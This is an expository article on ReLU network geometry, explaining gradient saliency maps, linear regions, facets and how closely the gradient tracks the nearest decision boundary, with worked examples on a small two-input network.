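# Saliency Maps, Linear Regions and the Nearest Decision Boundary in ReLU Networks

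## What are a saliency map, a decision boundary and a linear region?

A saliency map is a list of numbers, one for each feature of an input, that ranks the features by their influence on a neural network's output. For an image, the features are pixels, and people usually display the map as a second image in which the influential pixels are bright. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which gives the rate at which an output score changes as each feature changes. Researchers use saliency maps to explain why a classifier put an input in one class rather than another. How well a gradient explains this depends on where in the input space the predicted class changes and where the gradient itself changes. In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), both sets of locations are made up of flat pieces, and in small networks one can work them out by hand.

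### Scores and gradients

A classifier with K classes takes an input x, a vector of features, and computes one score per class, f₁(x) to f_K(x). These scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Most networks then apply a softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

Pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σₖ exp(fₖ)

The softmax does not change the ranking of the classes, so an analysis of the predicted class can use the logits alone. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) takes this approach.

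Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the gradient saliency map for large image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. For a given image and class i, they computed the derivative of fᵢ with respect to every pixel, which takes a single pass of backpropagation. For display, they took absolute values and, in colour images, kept the largest value across the channels at each pixel. The signs matter for geometry, so from here on "saliency map" will mean the full signed gradient. They justified the method by starting with a linear score, fᵢ(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near the given image it is close to a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and reached a 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winner,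 without training on any location labels. This is decent evidence that the maps are related to where the object is, but it doesn't show what would change the class.

They worked with logits rather than softmax probabilities, because a probability can rise merely through a fall in the other classes' scores. For a question about class changes, though, the other scores are half of the matter. Suppose f₁ = 3x₁ + 5x₂ and f₂ = 5x₂. The saliency map of the first logit is (3, 5), with x₂ on top, yet x₂ has no effect whatever on which class wins. The relevant quantity is the margin, the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a rival, which here is 3x₁. (With two classes the gradient of the probability P₁ is a positive multiple of the margin's gradient, so either will do. With more classes it is a weighted sum of the gradients of several margins, and generally not parallel to any of them.)

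### The linear classifier

Suppose there are two classes and the margin is m(x) = w·x + b. This function is affine because of the constant b, but the literature often calls such functions linear. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. Here it is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, which is a line if the input has two features and a plane if it has three. If u and v both lie on the boundary, subtracting their equations gives w·(u − v) = 0, so w is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary. The vector w is also the gradient of the margin at every input.

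The distance follows in two lines. A step δ that carries x onto the boundary must satisfy w·δ = −(w·x + b). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so no such step can be shorter than

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

and the step δ = −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖² has exactly this length. It runs along the normal and ends at the foot point, where the perpendicular from x meets the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, made this formula the building block of an algorithm that searches for small changes of an image that alter its class. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), for instance, the margin is 20, the norm of w is 5 and the distance is 4. The step is (−2.4, −3.2) and the foot point (0.6, 0.8).

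One vector thus gives both the importance of each feature to the score and the direction of the shortest path to a different class. Wang and colleagues go further and claim that the normal is the only vector that faithfully explains a linear model's classification. This assumes that explaining a classification means describing its boundary, and someone who only wants to know which features raise the score might disagree. For a linear model with two classes, both views lead to the same vector, w. Several later methods average the gradient over many inputs, but they also give w here because the gradient is the same at every input.

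The link between the gradient and the shortest step holds for Euclidean distance. If distance instead means the largest change to any single feature, the denominator in the distance formula becomes the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, the distance is then 20/7, about 2.86, and the shortest step lowers both features by that amount, so it does not follow the direction of w. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) uses a general formula that covers both distances.

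With more than two classes, each class j other than i has its own hyperplane, with normal wᵢ − wⱼ, and together these hyperplanes bound the convex set of inputs on which class i scores highest. The distance to each hyperplane is the margin between the two classes' scores divided by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, so the nearest hyperplane need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, a class that scores 2 below class i and has a normal of length 1 has its hyperplane at distance 2, while a class that scores 3 below and has a normal of length 3 has its hyperplane at distance 1.

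### One activation pattern, one affine map

A hidden neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, the pre-activation z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. A plain ReLU network has no other nonlinearity before the softmax. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. When this pattern is fixed, each ReLU just multiplies its z by 1 or 0.

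For two hidden layers, with weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and bias vectors b₁, b₂, b₃, let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. These matrices mask the neurons that are off, and the logits become

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = Vx + a

with

V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

Croce and colleagues give the form for any depth, in which each further layer adds one mask and one weight matrix to the product. Row i of V is the gradient of logit i, which is its saliency map. The margin between classes i and j is w·x + b, where w is row i of V minus row j, and b is entry i of a minus entry j. So for these networks, the linear function behind the saliency map is exact as long as the activation pattern stays the same.

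A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is small enough to do by hand. Call it the example network. Its margin is

m(x) = 7 − ReLU(x₁ + 5) + ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 4·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

A positive margin means class A and a negative margin means class B. If we give A the logit m and B a constant logit of zero, the saliency map of A is the gradient of the margin. At the input (0, 1.25), the three pre-activations are 5, −1 and 0.25, so the pattern is on, off, on. The mask removes the middle neuron, which leaves w = −1·(1, 0) − 4·(0, 1) = (−1, −4) and b = −1·5 − 4·(−1) + 7 = 6. The margin is therefore 6 − x₁ − 4x₂, which is 1 at this input.

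The same formula holds at every input with the same pattern, which means wherever x₁ is above −5 and at most 1, and x₂ is above 1. This set of inputs is a linear region, and the region that contains the input under study is its home region. Linear regions are always convex. The pre-activations of the first layer are affine functions of x. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, those of the second layer are affine too, and the same holds for each later layer. Each hidden neuron therefore contributes one linear inequality, and the region is the intersection of the corresponding half-spaces. It is called a convex polytope even if it is unbounded, like the strip just described. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that linear regions are convex polytopes for any piecewise linear activation and bases an explanation method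 called OpenBox on this result.

"Linear region" has no single agreed definition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in use, and they give a two-input network that has seven regions under one definition and three under another. Some definitions are based on the activation pattern, while others depend only on the function and merge neighbouring patterns that share an affine map. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use "linear region" for the merged kind, which need not be convex, and "activation region" for the other. They also show that the two counts are very similar for generic weights. The definition by pattern, excluding sets with zero volume, is more convenient for saliency maps because a single forward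 pass gives both the pattern and the inequalities that define the region.

### Facets and decision boundaries

The flat faces of a linear region are called facets, and one neuron switches on or off at each facet. Several neurons can switch at the same facet only for a set of weights of measure zero, as Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) prove in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*. Not every neuron gives every region a facet, because some of the inequalities are redundant. In the example network, x₁ − 1 can be positive only if x₁ + 5 is too, so only six of the eight patterns occur, and the regions with x₁ below −5 have no facet from the second neuron.

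Facets and decision boundaries are both flat and both divide the input space, but the gradient changes at a facet, while the class changes at a decision boundary. If we move down from (0, 1.25), we cross a facet at x₂ = 1, where the third neuron switches off and the gradient jumps from (−1, −4) to (−1, 0). The margin there is 2, so the class is A on both sides. If we move up instead, we cross the decision boundary at x₂ = 1.5, where the margin passes through zero and the class changes to B. No neuron switches there, so the gradient stays at (−1, −4).

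Within one region the margin is affine, so the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, is flat. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) treats each piece of the boundary as a linear constraint between two class scores, just like the constraints that come from neurons. The boundary bends where it passes from one region to the next. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) plots this exactly for small networks, showing a boundary that is a single straight line inside each region but bent overall. In the example network, the piece inside the strip runs along x₁ + 4x₂ = 6 and ends at (1, 1.25), where the boundary meets a facet and turns horizontal. A region can also contain no piece of the boundary, in which case all its inputs belong to one class.

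Facets in deeper networks bend too. In the network of Stargalla and colleagues, with inputs x and y, the pre-activation of one second-layer neuron simplifies to y − ReLU(x). This neuron switches along y = 0 for negative x and along y = x for positive x. The bend is at x = 0, where a first-layer neuron switches. Hanin and Rolnick call such switching sets "bent hyperplanes" and show that, for almost all weights, they can bend only where they meet the switching set of a neuron in an earlier layer.

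### Which networks are piecewise linear

This description also fits many networks besides the plain ReLU network. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) includes fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and skip connections, all of which are linear maps. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, so the only change is that this slope replaces the zeros in the masks. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a block, can be written using ReLU because max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q), and *Analysis of function approximation and stability of general DNNs* (2022) builds the maximum of a larger block from maxima of two values. The pattern must then also record which value was largest. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values, is affine at inference because its mean and variance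 are constants. During training they depend on the other inputs in the batch, so the description no longer holds.

Networks with smooth activations such as softplus, GELU and the hyperbolic tangent are not piecewise linear. Softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βz)), approaches the ReLU as β grows, but for any finite β its slope varies continuously, so there are no regions with a constant gradient. Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies vectors that depend on the input by softmax weights that also depend on the input, so a transformer would not be piecewise linear even if every activation were a ReLU. For all these networks, a linear description is at best a local approximation.

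A linear classifier has one linear region, the whole input space, so its gradient can describe a boundary at any distance. Trained ReLU networks have many regions. Hanin and Rolnick counted them on planes through pairs of MNIST training images (handwritten digits) and found roughly half the square of the number of neurons, or about 1,800 on a single plane for a network with 60 neurons. The gradient at an input is exact for the region containing that input, but the nearest change of class may lie in another. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) calls such derivatives "inherently unstable", though people rely on them to explain predictions. Does the gradient of a ReLU network still point along the shortest path to a different class, as it does in a linear classifier, when that path may leave the input's region?

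## How are the gradient, the facets and the decision boundary related?

The path from an input to another class may cross several facets, and the gradient can change at each one. Because a ReLU network is continuous, the change at a facet must be parallel to the facet's normal. This constraint also determines how the decision boundary bends there.

### The gradient as a sum of facet normals

A neuron's facet lies where its pre-activation z is zero. Within one region z is affine, z(x) = u·x + β, so u is normal to the facet, just as w is normal to the boundary of a linear classifier. Since u is also the gradient of z, the facet's normal is the neuron's own saliency map. Fromherz and colleagues compute these normals by backpropagation from the activation pattern alone.

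With one hidden layer, the margin has the form

m(x) = c + Σₖ vₖ·ReLU(uₖ·x + βₖ)

where vₖ is neuron k's weight to the predicted class minus its weight to the rival. Inside a region, the neurons that are off drop out and the gradient is

w = Σ vₖuₖ, summed over the neurons that are on

So the saliency map of the margin is a weighted sum of the facet normals of the active neurons. In the example network the normals are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights −1, 1 and −4. The two facets at x₁ = −5 and x₁ = 1 and the one at x₂ = 1 cut the plane into six regions:

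| Region | Neurons on | Margin | Gradient | Decision boundary inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ < −5, x₂ < 1 | none | 7 | (0, 0) | none |
| −5 < x₁ < 1, x₂ < 1 | 1 | 2 − x₁ | (−1, 0) | none |
| x₁ > 1, x₂ < 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | (0, 0) | none |
| x₁ < −5, x₂ > 1 | 3 | 11 − 4x₂ | (0, −4) | x₂ = 2.75 |
| −5 < x₁ < 1, x₂ > 1 | 1, 3 | 6 − x₁ − 4x₂ | (−1, −4) | x₁ + 4x₂ = 6 |
| x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 5 − 4x₂ | (0, −4) | x₂ = 1.25 |

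The second row shows the home region of the input (0, 0), where the gradient is nonzero but there is no decision boundary. In the third row, two neurons respond to x₁ with opposite weights, so their contributions cancel and the gradient is zero.

In a deeper network, the same sum runs over the last hidden layer, with the gradient of each neuron's pre-activation in place of uₖ. That gradient is a weighted sum over the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. So every saliency map of a plain ReLU network is a combination of the weight vectors of the first-layer neurons that are on, with the later layers supplying only the coefficients.

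### How the gradient changes at a facet

Take two regions that share a facet, and let m⁻ and m⁺ be the affine formulas for the margin on the two sides. The network is continuous, so the formulas agree on the facet. Their difference is affine and vanishes on a flat piece with one dimension less than the input space, so it vanishes on the whole hyperplane u·x + β = 0 that contains the piece. An affine function with this property is a multiple of u·x + β. Taking gradients gives

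w⁺ − w⁻ = s·u

for some number s. Lindsey (2026), in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*, proves this for every continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces. The gradient can change only along the facet's normal. If the slope along the facet changed too, the two pieces would come apart.

For almost all weights, only one neuron switches at a facet. All the other masks stay the same, so near the facet the margin is an affine function plus s·ReLU(z), where s is the derivative of the margin with respect to the neuron's output. By the chain rule, s is a sum over the paths from the neuron to the margin that pass only through neurons that are on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. If u points to the side where the neuron is on, the jump in the gradient is s·u, which has length |s|‖u‖. In a network with one hidden layer, s is the output weight vₖ.

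The gradients in the table follow the rule. Crossing x₁ = 1 from left to right adds (1, 0) to the gradient, whether x₂ is above or below 1. Crossing x₂ = 1 upwards adds (0, −4), whatever the value of x₁. Moving from (0, 0.99) to (0, 1.01) therefore takes x₂ from having no influence on the margin to having the most, although the margin only falls from 2 to 1.96.

For images, the rule determines which pixels of the saliency map can change when a neuron switches. A neuron in the first layer of a convolutional network depends only on the pixels under its filter, so the map changes only at those pixels. A neuron in a later layer depends on a larger patch, so more of the map can change. In a fully connected network, a single switch can change the whole map.

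In a network with one hidden layer, the jump is the same all along each hyperplane. *Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks* (Fu, 2025) shows that, for networks without biases and with rational weights, one hidden layer can compute a function exactly when the function has this property. With more layers, the jump can vary from one facet of a neuron to another, because s depends on which later neurons are on and u on which earlier ones are.

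The jump can also be zero if every path from the neuron to the output runs through a neuron that is off, or if two neurons switch at the same place and their jumps cancel, as in ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, which has no bend. Lindsey therefore distinguishes the subdivision produced by the hidden neurons from the set where the output actually bends, which can be smaller. When regions are defined by activation pattern, the gradient can change only at facets, though it may not change at every facet.

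Since the gradient is constant inside each region, the ordinary second derivative is zero there and does not exist at a facet where the gradient jumps. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the jump as a substitute and argues that the largest jumps come from neurons in the narrowest layer. Lindsey also proves that two continuous piecewise linear functions with the same jumps at the same facets differ only by an affine function. If the gradient is known in one region, adding the jumps along any path to another region gives the gradient there. In the example network, going once around the corner (1, 1) adds (1, 0) and (0, −4) to the gradient and then subtracts both, so the jumps sum to zero.

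### Why the decision boundary bends

When the decision boundary reaches a facet, the margin at the meeting point is zero under the affine formulas on both sides. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) use this continuity in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* to show that the boundary must continue into the neighbouring region. Its normal is w on one side of the facet and w + s·u on the other. The two normals differ by s·u, a multiple of the facet's normal, so the boundary bends unless this difference is zero.

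In the example network, the decision boundary has three pieces, a sloping one between two horizontal ones. The normal changes from (−1, −4) to (0, −4) at the bend at (1, 1.25). The sloping piece meets the facet x₁ = −5 at its other end, (−5, 2.75), and the boundary continues left along x₂ = 2.75.

Balestriero and colleagues measure the bend by the angle θ between the two normals:

cos θ = |w·w′| / (‖w‖‖w′‖)

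where w′ is the normal on the far side. At (1, 1.25) this gives 16/(4√17) ≈ 0.97, an angle of about 14 degrees. The biases do not enter the formula directly, though they do determine where the facets lie. Multiplying all the output weights by ten makes every gradient ten times longer and leaves every angle as it was. The size of the gradient alone therefore cannot measure how curved the boundary is.

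The angle of the bend depends on the size of the jump relative to the part of the gradient that does not change. At (1, 1.25), the component along the facet is 4 in absolute value on both sides, while the component across the facet goes from −1 to 0, so the normal turns by arctan(1/4). If the component along the facet were 1, the same jump would turn the normal by 45 degrees. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the boundary bends more sharply where few neurons are on. For example, in a network with one hidden layer and mutually perpendicular weight vectors, a neuron that switches on adds a vector at a right angle to the existing gradient. The tangent of the bend angle is the length of this vector divided by the length of the existing gradient. When few neurons are on, that gradient is short, so the turn is large.

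A decision boundary must bend several times to enclose a bounded set of inputs, and it can bend only at facets, of which small networks have few. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) prove in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* that, for almost all weights, each decision region of a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of n + 1 neurons has at most one bounded connected piece. For example, such a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons can enclose one bounded area of a class in the plane, but not two separate ones.

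### Facets of deeper layers

The facets of a neuron in a later layer bend for the same reason as the decision boundary, because the neuron's pre-activation is also a continuous piecewise linear function of the input. If a second-layer neuron k receives the output of a first-layer neuron j with weight Wₖⱼ, the normal of k changes by Wₖⱼuⱼ where j switches on. In the network of Stargalla and colleagues, the second-layer neuron with pre-activation y − ReLU(x) has normal (0, 1) for negative x and (−1, 1) for positive x. The change, (−1, 0), is the weight −1 times the first-layer neuron's normal (1, 0), and it turns the facet by 45 degrees.

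With more bends, the switching set can close on itself. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) draw a network with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer neurons divide the plane into seven regions, one of which is a triangle in the middle. The second-layer neuron's switching set is a ring of six segments around the triangle, with one segment in each of the other regions. A bent switching set can also consist of several disconnected parts.

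The decision boundary between two classes is also where a neuron switches on or off, if we treat the margin as the pre-activation of one more neuron on top of the network. The boundary therefore bends at the facets of all the hidden layers, whereas the facets of any one hidden layer bend only at those of earlier layers.

### How many neighbours a region has

Each facet leads to one neighbouring region, so the number of neighbours is the number of ways the saliency map can change when an input crosses a single facet. A region of a network with a million neurons could in principle have a million neighbours. Gaines and Bi prove that the regions of a fully connected ReLU network have at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of input features. The bound holds for any width and depth, again for almost all weights.

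The proof adds the neurons one at a time, layer by layer. Let R be the number of regions and F the number of facets. Suppose a new neuron's switching set has r flat pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two, so R grows by r. The pieces are new facets, and the switching set also cuts some number q of old facets in two, so F grows by r + q. The r pieces form a subdivision of dimension d − 1 and meet each other at the q cuts, so by induction on the dimension q is at most (d − 1)r. F therefore grows by at most d·r when R grows by r. Since the count starts with one region and no facets, F never exceeds d·R. Each facet borders two regions, so the average number of neighbours is 2F/R, which is at most 2d.

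The example network has six regions and seven facets. Each facet borders two regions, so a region has 14/6, or about 2.3, facets on average, which is below the bound of 4. Two of the facets are parallel, which the theorem's conditions exclude, but the bound still holds here. Every region has at least d neighbours, or at least as many as there are neurons in the first layer if that number is smaller. For networks with one hidden layer, the average tends to 2d as the width grows.

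Gaines and Bi also enumerated all the regions of small trained networks. With four inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, they found about 624,000 regions with 7.85 neighbours on average, just under the bound of 8. With five inputs, the same architecture had about 5 million regions with 9.80 neighbours on average. They also show that getting from any region to any other requires crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ facets, for ℓ layers of width m, regardless of the number of inputs. This bound is very loose. For the four-input network it is 83,521, while the measured value was about 76.

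For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the first bound means that regions have at most 1,568 neighbours on average. But this average counts every region equally, whether or not it contains a real image. In networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and California house prices, Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours. Enumerating every region at the pixel level is infeasible, so for the two image sets they used hidden representations of 5 and 10 dimensions. It is therefore unclear how large the excess is for real images.

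*Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (Dhayalkar, 2025) claims that at random initialisation a region's number of neighbours follows a binomial distribution over all the neurons. This can't be exactly right, because a binomial distribution gives some probability to a region with no neighbours, which the lower bound of Gaines and Bi rules out. The proof sketch assumes that each neuron's hyperplane crosses a region independently of the others, and the experiments use only networks with two inputs.

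### Which score to differentiate

So far we have used the gradient of the margin, but many saliency maps use the gradient of a single logit. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes the gradient of each output as normal to the hyperplane used for classification. This is true if the network has one output and the class depends on its sign. With several classes, the margin's gradient, ∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ, is normal to the boundary between classes i and j. The gradient of fᵢ alone is normal to the sets on which fᵢ is constant, which are generally not decision boundaries.

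A single logit's gradient can change even when the classifier's predictions do not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g to every logit adds ∇g to every logit's gradient and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The term 5x₂ in both of the earlier linear scores is one such function. In the example network, adding 10x₁ to both logits takes only two extra neurons and changes the gradient of A's logit at (0, 1.25) from (−1, −4) to (9, −4).

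Could training produce such a shared function? The usual loss is the cross-entropy, whose derivative with respect to logit c is p_c − t_c, where p_c is the predicted probability and t_c the target. These derivatives add up to zero over the classes, so the loss exerts no pull on the part that all the logits share. To see what a logit's gradient contains, write f̄ for the mean of the K logits. Then

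∇f_c = ∇f̄ + (1/K) Σⱼ (∇f_c − ∇fⱼ)

The first term is the shared part, which could be anything without changing the classifier's predictions. The second is an average of margin gradients in which every rival class has equal weight. Even if the shared part is zero, the runner-up in a 1,000-class network has a weight of only 1/1,000, the same as a class with a predicted probability near zero.

Yet maps of single logits often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the exponential of a logit can be read as an unnormalised density of the images in that class, so the logit's gradient gives a direction that makes the image more typical of the class. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), gradients became more structured when they trained a network so that this density matched the data better, and less structured when they made the match worse.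 Improving the match also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a logit's map can show what the class looks like without showing where the decision boundary is.

The softmax probability does not have the problem of the shared function. Its logarithm is

log p_c = f_c − log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

and the derivative of the last term is Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ. Since the probabilities add up to one, we can also write ∇f_c as Σⱼ pⱼ∇f_c, which gives

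∇log p_c = Σⱼ pⱼ(∇f_c − ∇fⱼ)

This is a weighted sum of margin gradients in which each rival's weight is its probability. The gradient of p_c is p_c times this vector, so the two maps rank the features identically. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the formula for p_c and generally recommend scores taken after the softmax, because the loss depends only on those scores. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which uses gradients with respect to a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The rivals' weights add up to 1 − p_c, so the gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident in c. This shortens the vector but doesn't by itself distort its direction.

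The mixture is close to the normal of a single boundary if one other class has nearly all the remaining probability. A runner-up whose logit is 5 above that of the third class has about 148 times its weight. If two other classes both have substantial probability, the mixture can be normal to neither boundary. For example, suppose a linear classifier gives classes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at some input, and the margin of class 1 has gradient (1, 0) against class 2 and (0, 6) against class 3. The gradient of log p₁ is then 0.3·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 6) = (0.3, 0.6). The margins are the logarithms of the probability ratios, log 2 ≈ 0.69 and log 6 ≈ 1.79. Dividing by the gradient norms gives distances of 0.69 to the boundary with class 2 and 0.30 to the boundary with class 3. The nearest boundary is therefore the one with the least probable class, and the gradient of log p₁ is about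 27 degrees away from its normal.

The gradient that describes the geometry of the decision boundary is that of the margin against one specific rival class. In a ReLU network, however, a distance computed from this gradient relies on an affine formula that holds only in the linear region that contains the input.

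## When does the gradient point to the nearest boundary, and when to none?

Take an input x with margin m and margin gradient w, and suppose that w is not zero. If the home region of x covered the whole input space, the classifier would be linear, and the nearest point of the decision boundary would be the foot point

p = x − m·w/‖w‖²

at distance

r = m/‖w‖

We call r the linear estimate of the distance. In a network with many regions, r can be wrong because p is not on the boundary or because another boundary point is closer. The estimate also has uses outside explanation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) examines whether such distances predict how well a network performs on new data.

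### The condition for success

For two classes, p is a nearest boundary point if two conditions hold:

1. p lies in the closed home region, meaning the home region together with its facets.
2. No point of the decision boundary lies closer to x than r.

The proof uses the network's continuity, which makes the affine formula for the margin hold throughout the closed home region. If p is in that region, its margin is m + w·(p − x) = m − m = 0, so p is on the decision boundary. Its distance from x is r, and by the second condition no boundary point is closer. If p is in the region's interior, the boundary is flat around p, with normal w, so the saliency map of the margin has the same interpretation as in a linear classifier.

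The second condition concerns only the other regions. At a point y in the home region, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a margin of at least m − ‖w‖‖y − x‖, which is positive whenever y is less than r from x. Any boundary point closer than r must therefore lie beyond some facet of that region. Ruling out such a point is the computationally hard part, because finding the smallest step that changes the class is NP-hard in general (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently).

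There is a simpler test that settles both conditions at once. If the ball of radius r around x lies wholly inside the closed home region, then p is in the region and no boundary point is closer. The largest ball that fits has a radius equal to the distance to the nearest facet,

d = min |zₖ|/‖uₖ‖, over all hidden neurons k

where zₖ is the pre-activation of neuron k at x and uₖ is its gradient. The test is then r ≤ d. Croce and colleagues prove this version for any number of classes, with r as the smallest of the linear estimates over all rivals. They also prove that when d is smaller than r, the class cannot change within distance d, so even a failed test gives a lower bound.

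In the example network, the input (0, 1.25) has margin 1 and gradient (−1, −4), so r is 1/√17, or about 0.243. The nearest facet, x₂ = 1, is 0.25 away, so the test narrowly succeeds. At (0, 1.2) the test fails, because r is about 0.291 and the facet is only 0.2 away. The gradient still gives the nearest boundary point, though, because the foot point, about (0.07, 1.48), lies in the home region and the part of the ball below x₂ = 1 contains only inputs of class A.

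Croce and colleagues counted how often the ball fits around test images (r ≤ d) in nine networks trained on handwritten digits, traffic signs or pictures of clothing. Under ordinary training, the share was at most 1.12%, and zero for the three convolutional networks. When they added a training penalty that pushes facets and decision boundaries away from the training images, the share rose to 99.97% for a network with one hidden layer on traffic signs, but only to 0.20% for the same architecture on digits. These shares are lower bounds on how often the gradient points to the nearest boundary. They are probably loose, because a network with 1,024 neurons has so many facets that one is nearly always very close to the input, whether or not it affects where the boundary lies.

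The two conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that a neighbouring region with a different activation pattern can have the same affine map. If p lies there, its margin is still zero and the argument goes through. The gradient can also have the right direction and the wrong length. Take a network with one feature t and margin

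3 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1)

At t = 0.5 the margin is 2.5 and the gradient is −1, which puts the foot point at t = 3. But the margin falls twice as fast once t passes 1, so the boundary is at t = 2. The gradient therefore gives the correct direction to the boundary, but the estimated distance is 2.5 instead of 1.5.

### A boundary that does not exist

At (0, 0) the example network has margin 2 and gradient (−1, 0). The linear formulas put the boundary at the foot point (2, 0), a distance of 2 away. But the second neuron switches on at x₁ = 1, and its contribution cancels that of the first, so the margin stops falling. At (2, 0) it is

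7 − 7 + 1 − 0 = 1

and the class is still A. The affine margin of the home region, 2 − x₁, is zero only on the line x₁ = 2, and the home region ends at x₁ = 1. Such a line is a phantom boundary: the zero set of the home region's affine margin, lying wholly outside the region where that margin applies.

The true nearest boundary point is in the region above, on the segment x₁ + 4x₂ = 6. The perpendicular from (0, 0) meets this line at (6/17, 24/17), or about (0.35, 1.41), which is on the segment because x₁ is between −5 and 1 and x₂ is above 1. This point is 6/√17, or about 1.455, from (0, 0). The closest point on either of the other two segments is (1, 1.25), at distance 1.60. The normal at the nearest point is (−1, −4), and the angle between it and the saliency map (−1, 0) is about 76 degrees, with cosine 1/√17.

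The map is a worse guide to what could change the class than the angle suggests. It gives feature 2 no weight, yet raising feature 2 alone to 1.5 reaches the boundary. Changing feature 1 alone never does, because with x₂ at 0 the margin stays between 1 and 7 for every value of x₁. The map does describe the local slope of the score correctly, since a tiny change in x₂ has no effect at (0, 0).

The cause is the third neuron, which is off at (0, 0) and so missing from the gradient, even though switching it on is the quickest way to a different class. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) describes the same problem in methods that improve an input by following its gradient. When the input sits on a facet, ordinary gradient descent rarely accounts for directions that would turn that facet's neuron on.

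Moving the input slightly can remove the problem, because the gradient jumps where the third neuron switches on. The inputs (0, 0.99) and (0, 1.01) have nearly the same nearest boundary point. At (0, 0.99), the real boundary is 0.49 away, but the phantom boundary is still 2 away and the saliency map is 76 degrees off. At (0, 1.01), the map is right, because the foot point is exactly the nearest boundary point.

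### Other ways to fail

A phantom boundary is the most complete failure, but the gradient can miss the nearest boundary point even when the foot point is real, or when the home region does contain a piece of the boundary. The example network is enough to show most of the cases:

| Input | Gradient | Foot point and linear estimate | Nearest boundary point and distance | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
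| (0, 1.2) | (−1, −4) | (0.07, 1.48), 0.291 | the same | nothing |
| (−5.1, 1.5) | (0, −4) | (−5.1, 2.75), 1.250 | (−4.8, 2.7), 1.237 | a closer segment in another region |
| (0.99, 1.04) | (−1, −4) | (1.04, 1.24), 0.206 | (1, 1.25), 0.210 | foot point beyond the real segment; nearest point at a corner |
| (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0), 2 | (0.35, 1.41), 1.455 | a phantom boundary |
| (2, 0) | (0, 0) | none | (2, 1.25), 1.25 | a zero gradient |

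**A closer segment in another region.** At (−5.1, 1.5) the foot point is a genuine boundary point in the home region, and the gradient is its normal. The sloping segment beyond the facet at x₁ = −5 is about 1% closer. The two normals differ by only 14 degrees, so the map is not far off. In other networks it can be as wrong as a direction can be. Suppose a network with one feature has margin

3 − ReLU(t) − 10·ReLU(−t)

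At t = 0.1 the gradient is −1 and the foot point, t = 3, is a real boundary point 2.9 away. But the nearest boundary point is t = −0.3, which is 0.4 away in the opposite direction, because the margin falls ten times as fast on the other side of the facet at t = 0.

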